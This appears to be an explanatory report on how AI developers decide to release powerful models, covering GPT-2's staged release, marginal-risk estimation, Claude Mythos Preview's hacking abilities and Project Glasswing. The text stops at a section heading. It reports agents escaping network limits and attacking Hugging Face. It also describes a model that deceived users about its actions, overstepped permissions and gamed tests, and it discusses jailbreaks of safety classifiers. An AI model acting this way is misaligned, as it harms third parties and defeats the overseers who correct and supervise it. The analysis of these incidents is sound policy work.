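# Releasing powerful AI capabilities: deciding what to open, publish or restrict, and how to inform and consult the public

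## What is being released, and who decides

In AI, a release is any step that lets people outside the developer use a model. A developer can give access to a few vetted organisations, sell a public product, or post a file that anyone may download. The choice matters most for frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because many of their abilities are dual-use. For example, a model that finds flaws in software helps both people who repair the software and people who attack it. In 2019 OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 over fears of misuse, and many researchers objected. By April 2026 leading companies were restricting several of their most capable models, including GPT-Rosalind and Claude Mythos, according to CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), a notice of a TIME article. CSET is a policy research centre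 at Georgetown University.

People arguing about release tend to treat three decisions as one. The first is who may use the model or build on it. The second is whether to publish discoveries, either about the model (such as a new training method) or made with it (such as a flaw in a widely used program). The third is what to tell people about the risks. OpenAI handled these differently for GPT-2. It withheld the full model, published a technical paper, and described the dangers in a short list of possible misuses. Some people approved of one of these choices and objected to the others.

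Some mistakes are also harder to undo than others. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can later cut off a user's access, but it cannot recall a published paper. A description of risks is just as hard to take back, and the Partnership on AI, an organisation that brings companies and outside researchers together, has asked whether such descriptions might give ideas to people who mean harm. But if developers do not describe the risks, outsiders cannot prepare for them or check them.

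A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes the file that holds them as both information, which people can inspect and copy, and a tool, which can finish an essay when run on the right computer. A developer that publishes the file gives away both, while one that keeps the file and answers requests over the internet lets people use the tool without giving them the information.

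### The range of access

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted the systems that developers had made public between 2018 and 2022 into six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, access through the cloud or an API, downloadable, and fully open. An API (application programming interface) lets other companies' software send requests to a model. Staged release doesn't fit well as a level because it is a schedule for widening access and can end at any of the more open levels. Vetting isn't tied to one level either, since a developer can screen the users of a hosted model or the people who download a file. The table adjusts for both points and also draws on Shevlane and on the list of controls for hosted models in Toh and Jain (2026), *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*.

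| Who has access | What the developer can monitor | What it can change | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff only | All use, if it keeps records | Everything | Everything |
| Vetted users of a hosted model | Each known user's requests | Rules, safeguards, usage limits | One user's access, or everyone's |
| The public, through a hosted product | Requests from each account | Safeguards, features, usage limits | Accounts, features, the whole product |
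| Other companies' software, through an API | Requests that the software sends | Safeguards, limits, permission to retrain | A company's access, or the model |
| Anyone who downloads the weights | Only what people report or post in public | Later versions | Nothing that people have already copied |
| Anyone, with weights, data and training code | Only what people report or post in public | Later versions | Nothing, and others can train the model afresh |

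Internal use looks like no release at all, and outsiders know least about it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers have become more open about external releases but disclose far less about how they decide on use by their own staff. Internal use can also affect people outside the company. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

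Vetting users does not fully prevent unapproved access. Solaiman points out that approved users can share passwords or screens, and a restricted download is even less secure because one recipient can send the file to others. In 2022, Stability AI opened its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights afterwards, but they leaked 12 days later.

The host of a model can watch for unusual activity, cap use, investigate abuse, update safeguards, cut people off and retire the model. Toh and Jain argue that none of this works on a copy on someone else's machine. Whoever holds the copy can also remove its safeguards. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of the open-weight model Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Another team removed the protections of a closed, hosted model through its owner's fine-tuning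 service, which gives a model further training on a customer's examples. However, the owner of a hosted model can detect such an attack and revoke the attacker's access.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls most downloadable models "open-weight" rather than the common term "open source", because their developers publish the weights but not the training data or the training pipeline. Not everyone can use a published model, since large models need hardware that few people own. *Beyond Release* (2025) therefore distinguishes a model's availability from people's practical means of using it.

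### Structured access

Shevlane calls the middle of this range structured access. The developer lets people use a model under controls but withholds what they would need to rebuild it. He compares this to a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Some are built into the model, and others are procedures, such as turning away applicants who plan to use it for medical diagnosis. The developer also needs controls on modification and reproduction, because a user who can retrain the model or build a copy can remove every other restriction.

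Shevlane thinks that publishing the harmless parts and holding back the rest fails for "how-to" information, because a person either knows too little to use the technology at all or knows enough to use it for anything. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code that produces text. Only people who found a substitute online could use the chatbot, and they could use all of it.

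Structured access leaves a lot of power with the developer, which usually has commercial interests. Shevlane concedes this and looks to regulation or independent bodies for a remedy. He also doubts that free downloads spread power in the way their defenders suppose, because each user gains the freedom to use the model as they like but no say over how others use it. That distinction is sound, but a researcher who depends on one company's interface has neither the freedom nor the say until the institutions he has in mind exist.

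### Who decides

Developers mostly decide what to release. Solaiman found this in 2023, when no standards body existed for release decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe much the same arrangement in October 2026, in which companies build the systems and make the decisions, while independent evaluators can examine the systems and issue warnings but cannot stop the companies.

Within a company, the leadership normally decides whether to release a capability, and safety staff supply test results and objections. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each linked that decision to test results in a safety framework, a set of published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. A framework does not settle who can refuse a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every developer to name the person who can stop a deployment, not just recommend a delay, and the person who is accountable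 for going ahead.

Governments set some of the terms by law. The European Union, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Governments can also ask companies to limit a release. According to press reports quoted in the blog post *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small group of business customers after a request from the Trump administration.

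Platforms that host other people's models also choose which ones to carry. Shevlane imagines a more active, central host whose experts would decide, for many developers, which capabilities each kind of user should get. Toh and Jain would give that job to independent bodies such as national AI safety institutes. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) makes a narrower proposal for a neutral "staged release board" that would pick the early testers, so that they need not fear losing access after an unflattering finding.

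The public rarely takes part in these decisions. Shevlane observes that "democratising" AI can mean that many people use it or that people collectively influence how developers design and deploy it. Developers have done far more to widen use than to give people this influence.

### GPT-2 and the origin of staged release

GPT-2 continued a piece of text by predicting one word after another. OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages, and it could often write coherently for a page or more. The company announced it on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, but withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right,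 and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work.

The plan to release in stages came only in May. OpenAI would publish a family of models of increasing size, and people would use the time between them to study each model's properties and effects. Size here means the number of parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. (OpenAI's early posts give 117, 345 and 762 million for the three smaller models.)

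| Stage, 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Withholds the larger versions and promises to discuss the strategy again in six months |
| May | 355 million | Judges that many groups could already train a similar model; shares larger versions with research partners |
| August | 774 million | Has spoken with more than five groups that replicated GPT-2 |
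| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Sees little added persuasiveness over the August model |

The date of the last stage comes from Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019).

CSET recalled that many machine-learning researchers saw the decision to withhold GPT-2 as a bid for media attention and harmful to academic openness, whereas people in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to start a norm, even if they did not think the model especially risky. Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine-learning research at Nvidia, told VentureBeat that withholding it hurt students and academics with the fewest resources and did little to stop malicious groups from replicating it. Hugh Zhang, in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), compared GPT-2 to Photoshop. He argued that faked photographs lost much of their force once everyone knew how easy they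 were to make, so the best defence against a deceptive technology is to make its power widely known.

Other critics cared more about evidence. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, complained that OpenAI had let a few journalists try the full model while researchers could not, and had published a list of risks instead of a proper risk assessment. Zhang granted that nobody would doubt OpenAI's results, given its reputation, but warned that other developers would lie. Their complaint depends on the difference between trust, which is the public's willingness to rely on someone, and trustworthiness, which is whether that someone deserves it. In February 2019 OpenAI was asking people to trust a claim about danger that outsiders had little means of checking.

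An independent researcher, Conor Leahy, soon announced that he had reproduced the model and would publish it in defiance of OpenAI, but he changed his mind after talking with the company and others. Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI also held back large models, so voluntary restraint spread further than the critics might have expected. One person who disagreed was still enough to get around it. Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate of Brown University, recreated an open version of the model. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports his view that secrecy slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for spotting their own output.

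In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. This is weak evidence either way, because OpenAI would have reported the same thing whether the model was harmless or its misuse had gone unnoticed. OpenAI had published weights at every stage, so it could not watch what people did with them, and it admitted that it could not know of every threat.

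The research with partners is more informative. Cornell University researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, and the three larger models scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, from smallest to largest. OpenAI cited the small gain between the last two as a reason to publish the full model. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. The nine-month delay gave time for these measurements, though OpenAI could probably have obtained most of them by sharing the model privately with the same partners, without the intermediate releases.

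Shevlane does not count GPT-2's release as structured access, because the smaller versions were worse at harmless tasks as well as harmful ones, and anyone who had downloaded one could alter it. Developers now mostly use "staged release" to mean opening a hosted model to a small group first and to more people later. A company can reverse a stage of such a release, but OpenAI could not have taken back the 355-million-parameter model once people had downloaded it.

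### Two inherited norms

People disagreed over GPT-2 partly because they disagreed about whether to follow science's norm of open publication or computer security's norm of coordinated disclosure. Open publication lets other researchers reproduce a result, find its errors and build on it. Machine learning was more open than many fields, with free papers and often free code. In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells whoever maintains the software, gives them time to repair it, and then tells the public. OpenAI described its February decision as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", another name for this practice.

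The comparison fits badly because coordinated disclosure needs someone who can fix the problem and an expectation that the details will become public. EFF pointed out that OpenAI had neither a vendor to notify nor a publication date. The Partnership on AI met the same difficulty with realistic fake video, which exploits a weakness in human eyesight that no company can fix. A developer could alert detection researchers, but it would have to vet them, and looking for the right people may reveal that the technique exists.

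The Partnership, whose members included OpenAI, tried to adapt both customs. It said a developer could time a publication by waiting until safeguards are ready, releasing in stages, announcing a fixed date, or holding back until an outside event, such as another group nearing the same result. The developer could also promise a date on which to reconsider. Zhang had asked OpenAI to set a fixed date if it really thought GPT-2 was dangerous, and setting one would also have answered part of EFF's complaint.

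The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (May 2021) made six recommendations. Researchers should report more about their work, including its likely consequences, and make it normal to discuss those consequences. Heads of research should review consequences earlier and commend staff who spot harmful ones. Conferences and journals should widen peer review to cover consequences and set up a separate process for judging papers' risks. These recommendations set out procedures but don't specify how much risk is too much, because researchers at the Partnership's own meetings had not agreed. Some thought consequences were not their concern, and the rest were divided on how to weigh openness against harm. The Partnership also listed ways its advice might backfire, such as by creating a false sense of security. Elsewhere it described a company that passes off the protection of its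 intellectual property as responsible publication.

Its later *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* is for developers deploying models. The developer selects the model's level of capability and one of four kinds of release (open access, restricted API and hosted access, closed development, or research release) and receives a list of matching practices. The guidance for open access notes that once the weights are released, the original developer cannot shut down the systems that others build with them, a problem that none of the listed practices can remedy.

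## Estimating what a release would add to the risk

When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, it listed ways people might misuse the model but did not estimate how much harm a release would add. People could already write spam and fake news without it. A developer needs to know the marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to that already posed by existing tools and knowledge. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating it. The paper is about models with downloadable weights, but a developer can follow the same steps for a hosted product or for access limited to vetted users.

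### The six steps

1. Name the threat. Say what the misuse is, how someone would carry it out and who that person might be, because a lone hacker and a government have very different means.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists. Criminals sent phishing emails and attacked infrastructure long before they had language models.
3. List the existing defences. Some are technical, like spam filters, and others are legal, like the laws against distributing images of child abuse.
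4. Look for evidence that the release would add risk. A model that repeats biology from Wikipedia adds little. An image model that anyone can fine-tune to make sexual pictures of a particular person adds a lot.
5. Judge how easily people could build new defences, including defences that use the model itself.
6. State the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty, such as how quickly models will improve or become cheaper to run.

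The fourth step depends heavily on what the release is compared with. A developer can compare publishing the weights with not releasing the model, or with offering it through an API. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the API is safe, since users get around the safeguards on hosted models too.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. Those six may still have been right about the danger, but none could show by itself that open models had increased it. The gaps also help explain why researchers disagreed so sharply. On biological weapons, for example, one group pointed out that language models give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, while another noted that the same information was already on the internet.

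Kapoor and colleagues assessed two cases themselves. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because defenders could use the same tools and there was no known successful misuse of open models for this purpose. They judged the added risk from sexual images of people who had not consented to be considerable, because the software runs on an ordinary phone, it had already harmed people, and nobody can withdraw the models once they are released. Social media platforms can remove the images, but people can still share them through encrypted or anonymous channels.

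The procedure leaves out some things that a release decision needs. It has no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of release, or to count what people lose when a developer withholds a model. It covers only known threats, and only deliberate misuse.

### Rivals, attackers and defenders

The marginal risk of releasing the same model changes over time. If attackers will have an equally good tool in two months whatever the developer does, releasing the model today adds about two months of extra risk. If nobody else will match it for three years, the release adds far more. Withholding a model therefore delays the risk, which is worthwhile only if someone uses the delay to prepare.

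The relevant date for estimating the added risk is when attackers can freely use an equivalent. A rival company may build one much earlier but restrict access through vetting and monitoring. Developers can easily confuse the two dates, and the mistake favours release because "others already have it" sounds like a reason to release even when those others are restricting access too.

The second thing to estimate is whether attackers or defenders gain more. In computer security, an attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender has to deal with all of them. But defenders can search their own code before they ship it, see far more of what happens on their systems, and pay outsiders to report flaws. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged these advantages enough to outweigh the attacker's, explicitly assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and spend money on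 using them, and that the balance would not shift dramatically as models improved.

How a developer releases a model affects the first of those assumptions. If everyone gets the model on the same day, defenders have no head start.

### How large was Mythos Preview's advance?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and called its hacking skills a leap. It gave the model only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software. Sceptics thought the company was exaggerating. They noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests and had been released without causing a catastrophe.

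The threat was that attackers would get hold of a model that could find flaws in software and exploit them, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. An attacker needs both skills. The risk was already substantial, since attackers had used automated tools for years. Existing defences included layers of protection that keep one unrepaired flaw from exposing a whole system.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, is the fullest public account of the fourth step, the evidence of added risk. It combines about fifteen tests into a single index, which mostly measures the ability to exploit security flaws. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), so models improving at the usual pace would have reached its score in about November. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead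 (interval: 1 to 5 months).

Epoch AI also found why the sceptics had seen so little difference. Some had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one outside organisations received in April. Others had relied on tests where both models scored close to the maximum, so the results could not show how much the models differed.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the April version on simulated computer networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack from start to finish without help. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on one of these networks, where no other model had succeeded. Epoch AI could not include this in its index because the institute had not published average scores for that network, so the result counts as separate support.

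The gain in exploiting flaws was real, but its size is uncertain, so the seven-month figure needs some care. Four groups of tests account for much of the jump, and Anthropic designed and ran one of them. Another, ExploitGym, switches off standard security protections, which makes success easier than it would be against a well-maintained system. The lower end of the interval, 3 months, is no better than the central estimate for GPT-5.5.

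The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. The best models had nearly maxed out every test of this skill that Epoch AI knew of, so it instead counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations had put on public record. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The new model may not account for all of the rise, because Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using it, and organisations were searching much harder than before. With the same money, they might have found many of these flaws with older models. AISLE, a security startup, said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview.

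Reports from users differed too.

| User | What it reported | How far the report goes |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | The model was as good as elite security researchers | It found no entirely new classes of flaw |
| Palo Alto Networks | A year's worth of testing took under three weeks | The claim covers leading models in general, including OpenAI's |
| Cloudflare | The model showed which minor flaws could combine into a serious one, with few false alarms | This concerns sorting and checking flaws more than finding them |
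| Curl, a widely used code library | One minor flaw and four false alarms | Other AI tools had reportedly searched the code already |

Curl's lead maintainer said he saw "no evidence" that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than earlier tools. Epoch AI inferred that earlier models had already found nearly all of them. That is a fair reading for Curl, whose code is among the most heavily audited in the world. It is much weaker evidence about the ordinary software that most organisations run, which nobody has examined nearly as closely and where a better model might find many more problems. The favourable reports may overstate the model's abilities, because they come from companies that Anthropic chose as partners.

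Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly better at exploiting flaws, and that its advantage in finding them probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and judging more accurately which flaws were serious. Those improvements help defenders, who otherwise spend many hours checking false reports. But only one test in the index was explicitly about defence, so there is more evidence about what attackers would gain than about what defenders would.

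The fifth step, the ease of new defences, depends mainly on how quickly flaws can be repaired. A defender who finds a flaw still has to fix it and get the fix to users, and a model that quickly exploits known flaws shortens the time available. Epoch AI expected that if such abilities became widely available, organisations would have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks. The evidence as a whole supports Anthropic's caution about a general release in April, but not the stronger claim that only Mythos Preview could find the flaws. A complete estimate of marginal risk would also need the number of additional attacks that would have succeeded, which none of the evidence provides.

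The advantage over rivals did not last long. On 1 September, less than five months after outside organisations received Mythos Preview, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had crossed the "Critical" threshold for hacking in its safety framework. OpenAI defines this as the ability, given the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model later scored 100% on ExploitBench, one of the tests behind Epoch AI's finding. OpenAI put stronger safeguards on Astra, so attackers did not automatically gain the same capability. But any developer planning to hold back a capability like this should expect a rival to reach it within months.

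### When the danger is the model's own conduct

Kapoor and colleagues were concerned with people who set out to do harm. A model can also cause harm that its user doesn't intend, particularly if it works as an agent, carrying out tasks on its own with access to files, accounts and other software. Estimating that risk begins with how often the model does things that nobody authorised, and whether anyone would notice in time.

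OpenAI faced this question in September 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, for The Wall Street Journal, that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it did worse than its predecessor in two areas of OpenAI's alignment tests, which measure how closely a model's behaviour follows what people want. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users the truth about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

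An agent that oversteps its limits and also reports its actions unreliably is much harder to supervise than an agent with only one of these faults. A user can correct an agent that oversteps if it reports having done so, and can tolerate some unreliable reporting from an agent that stays within its limits.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She explained that it had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). The fault therefore seems closely tied to what made the model useful. A week before the announcement, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions, including by accessing government websites without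 authorisation.

News reports disagreed on whether OpenAI had delayed the model or scrapped it. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) helps to settle this by reporting that OpenAI said it would build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while working on the faults. The company gave up on one version but kept its base model.

Outside experts mostly approved. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, called it "great news" that a company would stop a release when tests fell short. But he wanted independent oversight of these decisions and noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by staying within scope. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not fix the cause, so OpenAI would need to show that any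 improvement held in other situations.

Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone was debating the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But he said the published information did not show how likely this particular model was to cause harm. His research suggests that testing a single agent may not be enough, because groups of agents can behave in ways that nobody could predict from testing each one alone.

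The comparison with cars is a good one, except that carmakers have to meet safety standards set by others, whereas OpenAI chose the tests, set the pass mark and marked the results. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments to set enforceable limits, and was sceptical of companies' talk of slowing down. Jackson thought OpenAI had made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it. He argued that holding back a model costs a company money, and some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic. A competitor in a weaker position might decide differently.

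"No worse than the last model" is also a weak standard for release because the last model may itself fall short on a test that its developer did not run. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market, was better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. On the day OpenAI's decision became public, the UK AI Security Institute published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models. Jackson recounts that the model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, but that it also attacked targets it had described as real. OpenAI's and the Institute's results come from different tests and can both be correct.

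### Is a model safe if it stays inside the company?

A developer that judges a model too dangerous to release can keep it for its own staff. By late November, people at both OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing whether to do this with all of their future frontier models. More than two dozen sources told Mills (2026), for the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

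Her sources gave two main reasons for concern. First, developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models become better at earning the reward by cheating, including by getting around safeguards. Second, developers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the most advanced models show less of their reasoning and sometimes write a misleading version.

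Mills did not name her sources or say what share of employees agreed with them, so her report is better evidence of a serious dispute than of what most staff think. Outsiders also cannot check the claims about internal tests. In their replies, the companies did not deny the problem. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility began in training. It added that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

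Keeping a model internal greatly reduces one risk, because criminals cannot easily misuse a model they cannot reach. This is a strong argument against release when the model's main danger is that outsiders would use it for hacking.

It does much less about the model's own conduct. The clearest evidence is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that an unreleased model, which OpenAI had not named, played a key role alongside GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has since deactivated the unnamed model. So a model that no customer had ever used harmed another company, and OpenAI, which was in the best position to watch it, learned of the attack only a week after it happened.

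OpenAI's later rules reflect this. In August, when OpenAI could not yet rule out that its Astra model had critical hacking abilities, it paused any internal work on it that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also paused some of its frontier training for two weeks. It then resumed smaller-scale work under tighter controls but held back certain larger training runs for longer. One of these restarted on 28 August, after new security requirements were introduced. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed separate safeguards for three stages: isolating models during research, closely monitoring and testing them when staff use them, and guarding against large-scale misuse and misbehaviour once the public has access.

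Some people see a middle course in keeping the strongest models inside the companies while outsiders benefit through products for business, science or mathematics. This resembles Shevlane's structured access, and it would recover some of the benefits that society loses when a model is withheld. The developer would still have to control the model while it does the work. It therefore has to make a safety decision before its own staff start using a model, and arguably before it trains one, well ahead of any decision about release. Jackson points out that the public has to take OpenAI's word that its further work on GPT-6.1 Astra's base model will not lead to another breach.

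## Choosing who gets access, and when

A developer that decides to release a dangerous capability can give defenders access before everyone else. In computer security, the argument for doing so is that defenders have more to do than attackers. An attacker has to find a flaw, build an exploit and use it, while a defender has to find the same flaw, write a patch, test that it breaks nothing else, send it out, and wait for people to install it.

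*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) turns this race into a mathematical game. The developer first picks a release schedule. A defender and an attacker then compete over the same flaws in rounds, and a better AI model makes each player's steps more likely to succeed. When both get the new model at once, both speed up, but the attacker still has fewer steps to finish. When the defender gets it first, the attacker must use the previous one for a while. In the game, early access for defenders worked better than either an immediate public release or no release.

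The game is more convincing about the order of access than about how long a head start should last, because its estimates of how much AI speeds up each step came from a panel of language models. It also has only one defender, whereas a real developer has to choose which defenders get early access and which must wait. A patch protects only the people who install it, and it can put everyone else at greater risk because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw.

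IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* uses the term "differential access" for arrangements that favour defenders. A developer setting up such an arrangement has to decide whom to admit, how to verify them, what to monitor and when to widen access. Even choosing whom to admit is difficult. Hyperdimensional's *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* points out that companies that maintain software nearly always want its flaws fixed, but governments sometimes keep flaws secret to use them for spying or attacks.

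### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave eleven launch partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. Seven were large technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom), two were security firms (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), and the others were the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The company offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

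Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on. When one of them fixes an operating system, everyone who installs the update benefits. One early find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) traced what appears to be the fix in OpenBSD's public records and found that the surrounding code was about that old.

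By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic did not say how many the partners had fixed, although it reported that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Anthropic gave much fuller figures for its own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects.

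| Open-source flaws, by 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by outside security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Of those reported, patched | 75 |

(Some maintainers asked for reports before anyone had checked them, so the 530 include flaws that only the model had rated.)

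The model was right about most of the flaws, but maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious ones reported to them. Across all severities, only 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported to 281 projects were known to be patched, or about 6%. Coopersmith (2026) shared these figures from Anthropic with a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

Anthropic gave three reasons why the share of flaws patched was low. Many reports were recent, and its policy normally allows 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Anthropic had also probably missed some patches that maintainers made without an announcement. Finally, maintainers were so overloaded that some asked it to slow down. The first two reasons suggest that the eventual share will be higher, but the overload will not go away with time. Companies fixing their own code did much better, patching more than 2,100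 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on public sale.

Early access therefore helps most when an organisation can repair the flaws it finds. For a project run by a few volunteers, a better search tool mainly adds to the backlog of flaws to fix. Anthropic's spending did not fit this need well at first, as it allocated up to 25 times as much for using the model as for the groups that support maintainers. In August it announced a $35 million fund with more emphasis on patching, but this was also in credits, which do not pay for a maintainer's time.

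On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) places them in more than 15 countries, with many working in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

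Anthropic had limited time before similar capabilities spread, and it could only guess how much. In April it estimated six to eighteen months, according to Internet Governance Project's *AI Project Glasswing and the changing institutional economics of bugs* (2026). By June it expected many other companies to have such models within six to twelve months. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the best tools, far more than it could choose individually.

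### One model, two products

A week after the expansion, Anthropic separated access to the model from access to its hacking skills. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that the two products share the same underlying model. The company sold Fable 5 to the public with safeguards and offered Mythos 5 to Glasswing members with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

The safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for potentially dangerous requests. When one flags a request to Fable 5, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told about the switch. The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. Anthropic set them to be cautious, so they also caught harmless requests, but more than 95% of sessions involved no switch.

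This improves on the staged release of GPT-2, whose smaller versions were worse at everything, because most Fable 5 users lose almost nothing. But the dangerous abilities are now behind a filter in a product that anyone can buy, so a reliable way around the filter would give an attacker much of what Anthropic had kept from the public in April. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards on almost any request, and did not find one. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such techniques completely, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch people using them.

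The timing is harder to judge. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough for a general release. On 9 June it said that its safeguards were ready. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company had gone from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version in less than three months. Both statements could be true if the last tests finished that week, but outsiders had no good way of telling what had changed. (Anthropic later suspended both products for a time before restoring them.)

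In August the company added a way to use Mythos 5 without prompting it directly. Customers can have the model scan their code and receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but they cannot ask it to write an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour happens when a user can steer the model directly. The arrangement suits a hospital that wants its software repaired and has no staff who could use the model for more ambitious work. It is less useful to someone who has to investigate an unfamiliar attack.

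### The Cyber Verification Program

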